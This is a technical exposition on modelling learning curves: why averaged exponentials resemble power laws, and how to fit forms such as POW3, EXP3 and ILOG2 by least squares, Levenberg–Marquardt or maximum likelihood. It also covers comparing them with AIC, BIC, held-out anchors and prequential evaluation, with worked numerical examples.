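### When an average of exponentials looks like a power law

Psychologists long used a power law, which they called the law of practice, to describe how people speed up with practice. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort re-examined 40 datasets covering 475 people in 24 experiments on learning a skill. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, they found that an exponential described more than 80% of the individual cases better than a power law, and that averaging over people had favoured the power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports the same effect in its own data on forgetting, which come from a study of the sense of balance. The power law's error was on average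 31% larger than the exponential's when the researchers fitted each person separately, but the difference was negligible when they fitted one curve to all 921 measurements together.

Suppose many curves have the form exp(−λn), and the rate λ varies between them according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with shape s and scale θ. Their average is exactly (1 + θn)^(−s), which is POW4 with an asymptote of zero, even though each curve is exponential.

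For example, if every exponential curve starts with an excess error of 10 points and the decay rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.001 and a shape of 0.5, the average excess is 5.8 points at 1,000 examples, 2.2 at 10,000 and 0.7 at 100,000. A single exponential with the mean rate would have 3.7 points left at 1,000 examples and almost nothing at 10,000. By 100,000 examples, the slowest 8% of the curves account for about 84% of the remaining excess.

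Later work on practice has mostly supported the exponential, with qualifications. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, also attribute the power law to averaging, but object that both formulas assume gains shrink steadily from the start. Most of the experimental tasks they analysed favoured a delayed exponential, which allows slow progress at first. However, Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that several power laws joined end to end fitted 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each better than a single power law did, with a brief drop in performance at the joins. This is stronger evidence against a single smooth formula per person than for power laws over exponentials.

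The same artefact can arise in machine learning when researchers average curves over datasets. A mean curve over the 265 datasets of LCDB 1.1 would mix hundreds of rates, and could look like a power law even if no single dataset gave one. To learn which form suits a new dataset, it is therefore better to fit each dataset's curve separately and compare the forms on each one.

Averaging over training sets from one source is different, because the learning curve is by definition such an average. If some training sets lead to faster improvement than others, the slower decline of the average is the true shape of the expected error. The memorizing learner's power law arises in the same way. Hutter describes its error as a sum of exponentials, one for each level of frequency. The error for each situation falls exponentially, but the total, which is the error a user will experience, follows a power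 law.

Averaging over time also changes the shape of the learning curve. Hutter considers a learner that reports the mean of all its errors so far. If its current error falls faster than 1/n, the mean still falls only as 1/n, because the early errors stay in the total.

### One shape, several mechanisms

Novikov argues that a good POW3 fit is not evidence of a heavy tail of rare situations, because at least three mechanisms give the same formula: rare situations, a mixture of fast and slow learners, and, for curves against training steps, a loss function that improves quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Such curves can be told apart only at large sizes and over a very wide range of measurements.

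An exponent of 1/2, for example, is consistent with situations whose frequencies fall as 1/k², and also with a gamma mixture of exponentials with shape 0.5. Novikov's model can produce it even when all situations are equally common, if mastering new ones becomes harder as the learner improves, with the chance of mastery proportional to the square of the remaining error. An exponential fit does not identify its cause either, because the curve can come from equally common situations, a short list of candidate classifiers or two well-separated classes.

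This objection defeats the inference from shape to mechanism. It leaves the opposite inference standing, because what one knows about a problem can exclude some tails:

- If the number of distinct situations is finite, a memorizing learner's error must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/n. This rules out ILOG2 and any power law with an exponent below 1 as the final shape.
- If the list of situations never ends, an exponential is impossible as the final shape.
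- For Gaussian process regression, which predicts numerical values by averaging over a family of plausible functions, Viering and Loog report that the error averaged over problems cannot fall faster than 1/n for large n, provided the method's assumptions are correct. This rules out EXP3 there too.

These exclusions apply to the far end of the curve, which may lie well beyond any training-set size a forecaster cares about. Suppose frequencies are proportional to 1/k² but the list stops at 1,000 situations. Because the list is finite, the error must eventually fall exponentially. At 10,000 examples, however, it is 0.63%, against 0.69% for an endless list, a difference few experiments could detect. By 10 million examples, the error is about two thousand times smaller than the power law predicts. A forecaster who fitted POW3 to data up to 10,000 examples would therefore predict the error well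 up to 100,000 examples but very badly at 10 million.

When the situations can be identified, as words can, counting them also gives evidence that does not depend on the learning curve. Berend and Kontorovich describe the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example shows a situation not yet seen. The estimate is the number of situations that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by n. The same counts help to identify the tail. *Concentration inequalities* reports that, for frequencies proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the share of distinct situations seen exactly once approaches 1/(1+β), which is 1 minus the exponent of the learning curve. If half of the distinct words in a sample occur once, a memorizing learner's error should be falling as about n^(−1/2). For the tail that leads to ILOG2, the share approaches 1.

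When each situation is rarer than the last by a fixed factor, the Good–Turing estimate can be zero at training-set sizes where the true missing mass is not. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a given percentage for every possible distribution. A forecaster therefore has to assume something about the rare cases, either openly or by choosing a formula.

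## Fitting by least squares and ranking by the sum of squares

Theory seldom settles which form a learner will follow, so forecasters usually fit several forms to the same measurements and compare them. The standard way to fit one is least squares. Suppose there are k anchors, n₁ to nₖ, with measured errors e₁ to eₖ, and a form f whose parameters are still free. The sum of squares is

SSE = Σ (eᵢ − f(nᵢ))²,

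and fitting means finding the parameter values that make it as small as possible. Because of the squaring, one gap of 2 points counts as much as four gaps of 1 point.

In the spider-picture study by Pegler and colleagues, one of the networks, ResNet, had an average error of 14.36 points on a 100-point fear scale after training on 50 images and 11.04 points after training on 313.

### ILOG2 as a straight line

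ILOG2 is a straight line if the horizontal axis shows x = 1/ln(n) instead of n, so ordinary linear regression fits it:

1. Calculate x for each anchor.
2. Take the averages of x and e, here 0.2068 and 12.39.
3. Divide Σ(x − mean x)(e − mean e) by Σ(x − mean x)². This gives the slope a, here 40.6.
4. Set c to the mean of e minus a times the mean of x, here 3.99.

| Images | Measured error | 1/ln(n) | ILOG2 fit | Gap |
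|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.36 | 0.2556 | 14.37 | −0.01 |
| 75 | 13.45 | 0.2316 | 13.40 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 12.69 | 0.2171 | 12.81 | −0.12 |
| 150 | 12.15 | 0.1996 | 12.10 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 11.85 | 0.1887 | 11.66 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 11.20 | 0.1811 | 11.35 | −0.15 |
| 313 | 11.04 | 0.1740 | 11.06 | −0.02 |

Squaring the gaps and adding them gives an SSE of 0.080. The procedure needs no starting guess and cannot get stuck in a local minimum. An error cannot be negative, so if the regression returns a negative c, one can set c to zero and fit a alone, as Σxe/Σx².

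### A one-parameter search for EXP3 and POW3

EXP3 is not a straight line on any fixed axis, because b sits inside the exponential. But once b has a value, x = exp(−b·n) is just a number for each anchor, and regression finds the best a and c as before. So the fit reduces to trying many values of b and keeping the one with the lowest SSE. For the ResNet errors:

| b | a | c | SSE |
|---|---|---|---|
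| 0.0070 | 5.34 | 10.35 | 0.215 |
| 0.0090 | 5.48 | 10.71 | 0.151 |
| 0.0105 | 5.71 | 10.90 | 0.138 |
| 0.0120 | 6.01 | 11.03 | 0.149 |

The best value is close to 0.0105. POW3 works the same way with x = n^(−α), and its best exponent for these data is about 0.37, with an SSE of 0.080.

A useful check is whether the best value lies at the edge of the search range. If the SSE keeps falling as b shrinks towards zero, the anchors show no levelling off, and EXP3 approaches a straight line in n with an asymptote of minus infinity. The same happens with POW3 as α shrinks towards zero and the curve approaches LOG2. In both cases the data do not determine the asymptote, and the reported value depends on where the search stopped.

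Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, fitted POW3 to image classifiers in this way. They tried 99 exponents from 0.01 to 0.99, solved for the other two parameters by regression each time, and added a small penalty for exponents far from 0.5.

Statisticians call such problems separable because some parameters enter the formula linearly and others do not. *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (2026) describes the general method, variable projection, which solves for the linear parameters exactly at each value of the nonlinear ones, then minimizes the resulting sum of squares over the nonlinear ones. According to *Eccentricity Reduction for Quasicircular Binary Evolutions* (2024), an astrophysics paper, the method dates from 1973, is never worse than searching over all the parameters at once, and often succeeds where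 that search fails. It needs starting guesses only for the nonlinear parameters.

Eliminating even one parameter can greatly reduce the number of iterations a fit needs. *Least square fitting with one parameter less* (2015) fits a four-parameter formula to physics data. The usual algorithm took 391 iterations with all four parameters free and 58 after one linear parameter was eliminated, and the estimates were identical.

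POW4, WBL4 and MMF4 each have two linear and two nonlinear parameters. A grid of 100 values for each nonlinear parameter therefore requires 10,000 small linear regressions, which a laptop finishes quickly. This is a safe way to fit a single curve, but it becomes slow for databases with thousands of curves.

### Levenberg–Marquardt, starting values and bounds

Most published fits use the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which adjusts all the parameters together. It starts from a guess and repeats these steps:

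1. Calculate the gaps r between the measured errors and the current curve, and a table J showing how much the curve moves at each anchor when each parameter changes slightly.
2. Solve (JᵀJ + λI)·δ = Jᵀr for the change δ in the parameters. (I is the identity matrix.)
3. If the new parameters lower the SSE, accept them and reduce λ. If not, discard them and increase λ.

With a small λ, the algorithm treats the curve as linear in its parameters and moves directly to the predicted minimum, which works well near the solution. With a large λ, it takes short steps in the direction in which the SSE falls fastest, which is safer far from the solution.

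The fitted curve can depend on the starting guess. Kim (2022), in *Different approaches to fitting and extrapolating the learning curve*, compared fitting algorithms on learning curves from twelve learners and five datasets. Two-parameter forms reached their best fit with fewer than five starting points, but four-parameter forms needed more than ten, even when Kim chose the starting points by clustering the best parameters of other learning curves. Levenberg–Marquardt fitted every form better than Newton's method. Running Newton's method first and then applying Levenberg–Marquardt to its best result fitted the four-parameter forms almost as well as Levenberg–Marquardt alone, and was much faster.

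The algorithm can get stuck when EXP3 starts from a bad value of b. With b = 0.5, exp(−b·n) is 0.0003 at 16 examples and about 10⁻¹⁴ at 64, so the curve is flat at almost every anchor. Small changes in b then leave the SSE practically unchanged, and the algorithm may stop there. Rescaling the sizes to lie between 0 and 1, as Kim did, makes sensible values of b much easier to guess. This rescaling does not work for ILOG2, which has a pole at n = 1.

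Other failures are less obvious. In the physics example, a different starting point led to another set of parameters that also fitted the data well but gave very different values outside the measured range. If a curve is really exponential, POW4 fits it better and better as d and α grow together indefinitely, so the algorithm may reach its iteration limit even though it has found a good curve.

Researchers therefore need a rule for what counts as a failed fit. In *How does scaling a learning curve influence the curve fitting process?*, van den Oudenhoven (2025) ran 50 random starts for each curve and counted a fit as failed if it needed more than 800 evaluations of the formula or if its mean squared error exceeded 100, a very lenient limit for error rates between 0 and 1. A stricter check compares a four-parameter form with a simpler form it contains, such as POW4 with POW3. If the larger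 form has the higher SSE, its fit has failed and needs more starts.

Bounds keep the parameters in a plausible range. For example, Kim limited the exponent of POW3 to between 0 and 10. Kadie avoided explicit bounds by changing variables. Writing a parameter as the square of another keeps it from going negative, and a sine function keeps the accuracy limit below 100%. Kim also tried adding a penalty to the SSE wherever the extrapolated curve left the range from 0 to 1. A stronger version also penalized any forecast above the last measured error, which amounts to assuming that more data never increases error.

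Better algorithms cannot help when no curve of the chosen form resembles the data. Yan and colleagues found that the fitting error grew in proportion to how far a learning curve departed from a steady, slowing decline.

### Fitting the logarithm of the error

Taking logarithms turns the two forms without an asymptote into straight lines: ln(e) = ln(a) − α·ln(n) for POW2 and ln(e) = ln(a) − b·n for EXP2. This made the method popular when computing was expensive. Viering and Loog point out that the resulting parameters do not minimize the squared error on the original scale, which requires nonlinear fitting. The method also doesn't work for forms with an asymptote c, unless c is already known.

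A nonlinear method can still fit the logarithm of EXP3 or POW3 to the logarithms of the errors, which gives more weight to anchors with low error. A small gap r at an error of e becomes a gap of about r/e in logarithms, so each squared gap gets a weight of about 1/e². A gap of 1 point at an error of 10% therefore counts as much as a gap of 4 points at 40%.

van den Oudenhoven tested this with EXP3 on curves from 24 learners. Each fit used part of the smaller 80% of the anchors, and its score was the squared error, on the original scale, at the anchors left out, including the largest 20%. For 23 of the 24 learners, fitting the logarithms won on more datasets than fitting the raw errors or their exponentials. For decision trees it won on 61 of 72 datasets, against 4 for the raw errors. The thesis suggests that the method helps because it gives more weight to the later anchors, which are closer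 to the sizes being forecast. If so, the benefit comes from the weighting, and one could obtain it without logarithms.

An error of zero has no logarithm. Kadie gives the example of a classifier that happens to get all five of its test cases right. Van den Oudenhoven replaced errors of zero with 0.0001. The choice of replacement matters a great deal. On a test set of 100 cases, one mistake is an error of 0.01, so going from one mistake to none by luck would look like a hundredfold improvement. With a replacement of 0.001, it would look tenfold.

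### Weights and outliers

Errors at small anchors usually vary more between training sets, so it makes sense to give them less weight. Weighted least squares minimizes Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − f(nᵢ))², where wᵢ is 1 divided by the variance of the measured error at that anchor. The regressions above work the same way, with weighted averages in place of plain ones.

The weights can change the conclusion. Pegler and colleagues weighted each size in this way and obtained an asymptote of 10.45 for ResNet, with 95% of the total improvement reached at 439 images. The unweighted EXP3 fit above has an asymptote of 10.90 and reaches 95% at about 285 images, fewer than the 313 they had. At 50 images, their weighted curve differs from the measured error by 0.48 points, and the unweighted curve by 0.09. The two fits differ so much because EXP3 cannot follow both the steep early part of the learning curve and its slow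 later decline, and the weights determine which part it follows.

The weights are hard to estimate. With four models per size, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance, so a size whose four results happen to agree will get far too much weight. To avoid this, Hoiem and colleagues assumed that the variance is a constant plus a term proportional to 1/n, and estimated a single unknown from the whole curve. They also divided each weight by the number of models trained at that size, so that sizes with many runs would not dominate the fit.

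They tested the weights on 16 classifiers trained on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class, leaving out each size in turn and predicting its error from the others. The average prediction error was 1.21 percentage points without weights and 1.04 with them. For the largest size, the only one that tests extrapolation to more data, the weights reduced the average from 1.26 to 0.85.

Unlike weights based on variance, a robust loss protects against a run that went wrong, for instance because training failed to converge. Huber's loss grows with the square of small gaps but only in proportion to large ones. Forecasters often apply it to the logarithms of the errors, so that the threshold between small and large gaps is a percentage of the error. With the threshold at 5%, a gap of 30% counts 11 times as much as a gap of 5%, compared with 36 times under least squares. But a robust loss also gives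 less weight to a correct anchor that the form fits poorly. With only six or seven anchors, it is hard to tell a bad run from the first sign that the form is wrong.

### Kadie's case for maximum likelihood

Least squares gives the most likely curve only if the noise is continuous, normally distributed and equally large at every anchor. Kadie objected that test results have none of these properties. The number of correct answers is binomial, so it is a whole number, and its spread shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

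For example, suppose one curve predicts an accuracy of 30% where the measured accuracy is 50%, and another predicts 99% where it is 79%. Least squares penalizes both errors equally. But with 100 test cases, the first error is about 4 standard errors and the second about 20, computed from the predicted accuracies, so the second curve is far harder to reconcile with its data.

Kadie therefore chose the curve under which the observed results were most probable. In a small worked example, a candidate curve gives accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% at 100, 150 and 200 training examples, and there are two test cases at each size:

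| Training examples | Curve's accuracy | Test results | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | one right, one wrong | 0.70 × 0.30 |
| 150 | 80% | one right, one wrong | 0.80 × 0.20 |
| 200 | 90% | both right | 0.90 × 0.90 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives a likelihood of 0.027, or −3.60 as a natural logarithm. A flat curve at 67%, the overall share of correct answers, has a likelihood of 0.022, so the observed answers are about 1.2 times as likely under the rising curve. A program repeats this calculation for many parameter values and keeps those with the highest likelihood. An observed error of zero is not a problem, because each correct answer multiplies the likelihood by the accuracy the curve predicts.

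This method is harder to use than least squares. Every form needs an iterative search, even ILOG2, which has a closed-form solution under least squares. Kadie used a version of Levenberg–Marquardt and warned that a poor implementation could easily be a thousand times slower than a good one. The method also needs the number of right answers and test cases at each anchor, while many papers publish only average errors. The curve must stay strictly between 0% and 100% at every anchor for the probabilities to make sense, and neither ILOG2 nor POW3 does so at very small sizes.

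Repeated weighted least squares gives the binomial maximum-likelihood curve with less computation. Each anchor gets a weight of m/(f(1 − f)), where m is the number of test cases and f is the fitted error. The weights are recalculated from the new curve and the fit is repeated until nothing changes. Compared with these weights, taking logarithms overcorrects. An error of 10% should get about 2.7 times the weight of an error of 40%, but taking logarithms gives it 16 times the weight.

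Whether maximum likelihood improves forecasts in practice is less clear. Kadie used it to fit all five families of models tested, so the experiments do not compare it with least squares. The beta-binomial distribution, which also allows for noise from the random choice of training set, did not forecast consistently better than the binomial. With thousands of test cases and errors between 5% and 20%, the binomial distribution is close to normal, and least squares with sensible weights gives most of the benefit of maximum likelihood.

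### Why more parameters lower the sum of squares

Ranking the fitted forms by SSE favours those with more parameters. Suppose a form can match the true curve exactly, and the measured errors have independent noise with variance σ². With k anchors and p parameters, the expected SSE is (k − p)σ². This is exact for linear regression and approximate for nonlinear forms when the noise is small. Each parameter lets the curve fit some of the noise, which reduces the expected SSE by σ². With as many parameters as anchors, the curve can usually pass through every point, making the SSE zero.

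Bending towards the noise makes the curve worse at predicting new measurements. If someone repeated the experiment at the same anchors, the expected sum of squared gaps between the old curve and the new measurements would be (k + p)σ². The new noise contributes kσ², and the errors in the fitted parameters add pσ². For seven anchors, with forms that can all match the true curve:

| Parameters | Expected SSE on the fitted data | On new measurements |
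|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5σ² | 9σ² |
| 3 | 4σ² | 10σ² |
| 4 | 3σ² | 11σ² |

The two columns rank the forms in opposite orders. A form that cannot match the true curve adds the same misfit to both columns, so a third or fourth parameter helps only if it reduces misfit by more than it increases the error from fitting noise. The SSE alone cannot separate these two effects.

Experiments show the same pattern. Kim found that, given enough starting points, the forms with more parameters fitted the training anchors more closely. Hoiem and colleagues compared POW3 with a four-parameter version that had an extra power-law term. The four-parameter form had an R² (the share of the variation in the errors that the curve accounts for) of 0.999, against 0.998 for POW3. But when one of the five sizes was left out of the fit, its prediction of the error at that size was off by 1.30 percentage points on average,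 against 1.04 for POW3. With that size left out, the four-parameter form had as many parameters as sizes to fit.

The shape of the curve can matter even more than the number of parameters. Kadie scored each fit by the ratio of the best possible log-likelihood to the curve's log-likelihood, so that 1 is perfect. On learning curves from 100 soybean cases, a curve designed for learning data scored 0.969 and the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped form, 0.947. When Kadie used the same curves to forecast accuracy with 300 training examples, the curve designed for learning data scored 0.982 and the logistic curve 0.230. All 90 logistic forecasts across the three datasets were too high. Mohr and van Rijn therefore distinguish the best-fitting form, which describes the measurements, from the best-predicting form, which a forecaster needs.

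### Adjusted R², AIC and BIC

Several standard criteria correct the SSE for the number of parameters. Adjusted R² compares SSE/(k − p) instead of SSE. The others add a penalty, and the form with the lowest total wins:

- Akaike's information criterion: AIC = k·ln(SSE/k) + 2q
- Bayesian information criterion: BIC = k·ln(SSE/k) + q·ln(k)
- AIC corrected for small samples: AICc = AIC + 2q(q + 1)/(k − q − 1)

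Here q is p + 1, because the noise variance is also an unknown. From these formulas one can work out how far the SSE must fall before a three-parameter form such as POW3 beats a two-parameter form such as ILOG2:

| Criterion | 7 anchors | 15 anchors | 30 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 20% | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| AIC | 25% | 12% | 6.4% |
| BIC | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| AICc | 86% | 22% | 8.5% |

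Adjusted R² favours a third parameter whenever the SSE falls by more than a useless parameter would be expected to reduce it, so it is a weak safeguard. With seven anchors, AIC and BIC are hardly stricter. AICc requires such a large fall that a three-parameter form will seldom beat a two-parameter one, and a four-parameter form would have to cut the SSE of a three-parameter one by 99.8%. This strictness is reasonable with so little data, but it makes the ranking depend more on the penalty than on the measurements.

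Criteria such as AIC treat the anchors as independent, which they seldom are. Placing many anchors close together adds little information, yet it shrinks the relative fall in SSE needed to justify an extra parameter. The SSE values must also come from the same data, on the same scale and with the same weights, so an AIC computed from the logarithms of the errors is not comparable with one computed from the raw errors.

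AIC and BIC measure how well a form describes the measured range. AIC estimates how well the form would predict new measurements at the same anchors, and BIC estimates how probable the form is given the data there. The form that scores best on either criterion can still predict error poorly at ten times the largest measured size.

### The weight of the small anchors

Geometric spacing puts most of the anchors at small sizes. With sizes doubling from 16 to 16,384, six of the eleven anchors are below 1,000. Yan and colleagues' closer spacing gives 81 anchors over the same range, with 48 below 1,000 and only eight above 8,192. Someone who wants the error at 100,000 examples cares most about those last eight, but an unweighted SSE gives every anchor the same weight.

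The early part also produces the largest gaps between curve and data, because the error changes fastest there. If a form misses by 3 points at a small anchor and by 0.3 points at a large one, the small anchor adds a hundred times as much to the SSE. A form can therefore rank first by fitting the steep start closely, even if it fits poorly at the large sizes, where the forecast begins.

Weighting by inverse variance helps correct for noise, but not for a curve of the wrong shape. The smallest anchors can also be dropped, because a learner with 16 examples may behave quite differently from one with 16,000, but this throws away data, and the choice of cut-off affects the ranking. In either case, plotting the gaps between measured and fitted error against n is a useful check. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, advises examining these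 gaps because a pattern suggests that the form has missed something, while gaps due to noise should look random. If measured error is above the curve at the last three anchors, by a growing amount, the curve is already too optimistic before any extrapolation.

Zhao also warns that an error in the asymptote distorts the exponent α. Suppose the error is 15% at 1,000 examples and 10% at 4,000. If the asymptote is 5%, the excess error has halved and α is 0.5. If the fit puts the asymptote at 7%, the excess has fallen from 8 points to 3 and α is 0.71. A few noisy anchors at the flat end of the curve can shift the fitted asymptote from 5% to 7%.

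### Holding out the largest anchors

A more direct way to compare forms is to test them on anchors left out of the fit. Viering and Loog recommend splitting learning-curve data into training and test parts. For extrapolation, the test part should be the largest anchors. With seven anchors, one might fit every form to the smallest five, choose the form with the lowest sum of squared residuals on the other two, and refit it to all seven before forecasting.

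Scoring forecasts this way needs no formula for the penalty, because an extra parameter that only follows noise will usually make the forecasts, and so the score, worse. Forms fitted on different scales or with different weights can also be compared, as long as the final comparison is on the original scale. Both Kim and van den Oudenhoven judged extrapolation this way.

Holding out the largest anchors removes the most informative measurements from the fit, which are also the most expensive. It also tests only a short extrapolation. If the sizes double from one anchor to the next, holding out two anchors tests an extrapolation factor of 4, while the forecast itself may need a factor of 100. And because the score comes from only two measurements, noise in either one can change which curve ranks first. Testing each anchor in turn against a forecast from the smaller ones gives the prequential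 error and uses the data more fully.

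## Prequential evaluation: scoring a form on points it has not seen

Prequential evaluation tests a form only on anchors left out of the fit. A forecaster with seven anchors fits the form to the three smallest and forecasts the error at the fourth, then refits it to the smallest four and forecasts the error at the fifth, and so on up to the last. The form's prequential error is the sum of the squared differences between these forecasts and the measured errors. Computing it requires repeated curve fitting but no new training runs.

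Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed prequential evaluation as a general approach to statistics and formed the name from "predictive" and "sequential". In *Prequential Analysis*, a later conference tutorial, Dawid treats data as a sequence and judges a method by comparing each one-step-ahead forecast with the next observation. Others had similar ideas at about the same time. Hjorth and Holmqvist (1981), in *On Model Selection Based on Validation*, used validation to choose between models that forecast air pressure 6 to 24 hours ahead, and Hjorth later developed the approach under the name forward validation. Rissanen's predictive least squares, from 1986, sums the squared one-step-ahead prediction errors in linear regression. Aue and Burman (2018) think it grew out of cross-validation.

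### The procedure for learning-curve forms

With k anchors in order of size, the procedure is:

1. Choose m, the number of anchors in the smallest fit. It must be at least the number of parameters in the most flexible form under comparison.
2. Fit each form by least squares to the first j anchors, starting with j = m.
3. Calculate the fitted curve's value at the next anchor, subtract the measured error there, square the gap and add it to the form's total.
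4. Increase j by one and repeat until every anchor has had its turn.
5. Take the form with the smallest total and refit it to all k anchors before making the real forecast.

If f_j is the curve fitted to the first j anchors, the total is

Σ (e_{j+1} − f_j(n_{j+1}))², for j from m to k − 1.

All forms must forecast the same anchors. ILOG2 has two parameters and could start forecasting after two anchors, but its total would then include a gap that POW3's total does not. Adding a four-parameter form raises m to 4 for every form, which leaves only three forecasts when there are seven anchors.

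The winning form's total is a little too low, because the forecaster picked that form for having the smallest total. Hjorth and Holmqvist dealt with this by including the effect of model selection in their validation measure. For learning curves, that means choosing the form afresh at each step, using only the smaller anchors, and recording how well it forecasts the next anchor. The resulting total measures how well the whole procedure forecasts, including the choice of form.

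### The log score

A forecast can also give a probability distribution for the next measured error, to express its uncertainty. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the distribution gave to the measured value. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster sums them over the anchors.

Suppose the distribution is normal, centred on the fitted curve, with the same variance λ² at every anchor. As Määttä and Roos point out in *Robust Sequential Prediction in Linear Regression with Student's t-distribution*, the log score is then the squared gap divided by 2λ², plus a constant. It therefore ranks the forms in the same order as squared gaps do, whatever λ is.

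The two scores differ when the stated variance depends on the form or the anchor. If two forms both miss by 1 point, their squared gaps are equal. But if one stated a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the other 1 point, their log scores are 4.35 and 0.5, leaving out the constant they share. The log score heavily penalizes the overconfident forecast.

If the number of mistakes on a test set is known, the forecaster can use the binomial distribution, as Kadie did for fitting. However, the log score is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to what then happens. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a sequence that starts 0, 0, 1. After two zeros, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the proportion of ones is zero, so the forecast gives the 1 that follows a probability of zero. A curve that predicts an error of zero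 at the next anchor has the same problem if the model makes even one mistake there. Grünwald's remedy is to add a little imaginary data, such as half a zero and half a one, before estimating the proportion.

### Comparison with cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation also scores a form on points it has not seen. It fits the form to all the anchors but one and predicts the error at the anchor left out. Hoiem and colleagues did this for each training-set size in turn. *Prequential and Cross-Validated Regression Estimation* (Modha and Masry, 1998) describes how to choose the size of a neural network with either procedure.

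With seven anchors, leave-one-out gives seven tests. Five interpolate between smaller and larger sizes, one predicts the smallest anchor from larger ones, and only one extrapolates upwards. Every prequential forecast extrapolates upwards, but the prequential fits use only three to six anchors, while each leave-one-out fit uses six, nearly as many as the seven in the final fit.

Dawid has a more general objection to cross-validation. Although no point contributes to its own forecast, the fourth anchor helps to forecast the fifth and the fifth helps to forecast the fourth. Dawid considers this an indirect form of the bias that arises when a point helps to forecast itself. Prequential evaluation avoids this because it forecasts each point only from earlier ones. Dawid recommends it even for data with no natural order, where the forecaster has to choose an arbitrary one. Anchors are already ordered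 by training-set size.

Prequential evaluation is also easier to update than cross-validation. When a larger training run finishes, the forecaster adds one more squared gap to the existing total. Modha and Masry point out that a cross-validation total has to be recalculated from the beginning.

The two methods also differ in how strongly they penalize extra parameters. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that leave-one-out makes the same choices as AIC for large samples. Prequential evaluation behaves more like BIC, which penalizes parameters more as the data grow. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, object that leave-one-out gives the simpler of two models only limited support even when an infinite dataset agrees with it perfectly. Vehtari and colleagues had already replied that this property is well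 known and unimportant, and had questioned the assumption that one of the candidates is true. Gronau and Wagenmakers base their argument on the aim of explaining how the mind works, which they distinguish from prediction for its own sake. Someone who only wants to know the error at 400,000 examples is interested in prediction, so for learning curves the direction of the test is a better reason to prefer prequential evaluation than its stricter penalty.

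### What each parameter costs

The simplest case shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose the learning curve has already levelled off and the form is a flat line, with one parameter. The forecast for anchor t is the average of the t − 1 earlier errors. If the noise in each measured error has variance σ², this average has a variance of σ²/(t − 1). The new measurement has its own noise, so the expected squared gap is

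σ²(1 + 1/(t − 1)).

The σ² is unavoidable. The rest comes from estimating the parameter from limited data, and the first k terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to roughly ln k.

Rissanen, Roos and Myllymäki give the general result for linear regression in *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*. The expected squared gap at point t is σ²(1 + c_t), where c_t depends only on where the points lie. For p parameters, the c_t add up to about p·ln k, so the accumulated squared gaps exceed the noise by about p·σ²·ln k, provided the form can match the true curve.

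A useless parameter lowers the expected SSE by σ² but raises the expected prequential error by about σ²·ln k. BIC's penalty of ln k per parameter is about the same size, since raising the SSE by σ²·ln k raises k·ln(SSE/k) by about ln k. Määttä and Roos cite a proof by Wei that, in linear regression, choosing variables by accumulated squared prediction error finds the true set with probability approaching 1 as the data grow.

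### Seven anchors that double in size

Learning-curve anchors violate most of the assumptions behind these results. The theorem holds as the number of points grows without limit, but a forecaster may have only seven. It also requires new points to keep adding information about every parameter. When each anchor is twice the size of the last, n^(−α) shrinks towards zero, so later anchors help determine c but add less and less information about a and α. The results assume linear models and constant noise, but POW3 and EXP3 are not linear in all their parameters, and the noise is usually larger at small anchors than at large ones.

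For a few anchors, though, we can calculate the expected gaps directly. The table assumes anchors at 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 64,000, equal independent noise, and forms that can match the true curve. The POW3 values also assume α = 0.5 and small noise.

| Expected squared gap, in units of σ² | Flat line | ILOG2 | POW3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 8,000 | 1.33 | 2.84 | 10.74 |
| At 16,000 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.80 |
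| At 32,000 | 1.20 | 1.82 | 3.13 |
| At 64,000 | 1.17 | 1.63 | 2.40 |
| Total | 4.95 | 8.45 | 21.07 |
| Total from the large-sample rule | 4.85 | 5.69 | 6.54 |

The last row is 4 + p·ln(7/3), the rule applied to the fourth to seventh anchors only. It is accurate for the flat line but far too low for POW3, because every forecast lies outside the range of the fit, where small errors in the parameters affect the forecast most. POW3 has one more parameter than ILOG2 and its score is 12.6σ² higher, while the rule gives a difference of only 0.85σ².

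So ILOG2 will usually have the lower prequential error unless its shape is wrong by much more than the noise. Its misfit would have to average about 1.8σ per forecast to outweigh POW3's greater sensitivity to noise. That is about 0.6 points when the noise is 0.33 points, as it is for an error of 12.5% on 10,000 test cases. Training on more subsets at each anchor and testing on more examples reduces the noise and lowers this threshold in proportion.

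When all the anchors share a test set, its noise mostly shifts the whole curve up or down. Any form with an asymptote c fits the shifted points equally well, and its forecasts shift with them, so the gaps between forecasts and measured errors do not change. The shared noise therefore does not affect the ranking, but the prequential error also leaves it out and so understates how far a forecast may be from the error on new data.

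### Erratic first forecasts

Half of POW3's total in the table comes from its first forecast. With three anchors, each twice the size of the last, the curve passes through all three points and the forecast has a simple formula. Under POW3, every doubling multiplies the drop in error by the same factor, 2^(−α). If the errors are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the next drop is the second drop squared divided by the first, so the forecast is

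e₃ − (e₂ − e₃)²/(e₁ − e₂).

If the error falls by 1.0 and then 0.7 points, the forecast is a further drop of 0.49. But each measured error has a noise of about 0.33 points in the example above, so a first drop of 1.0 could easily be measured as 0.1. The forecast would then be a further drop of 4.9 points. Bounds on α prevent the worst of these forecasts, but the first gap can still outweigh all the others combined.

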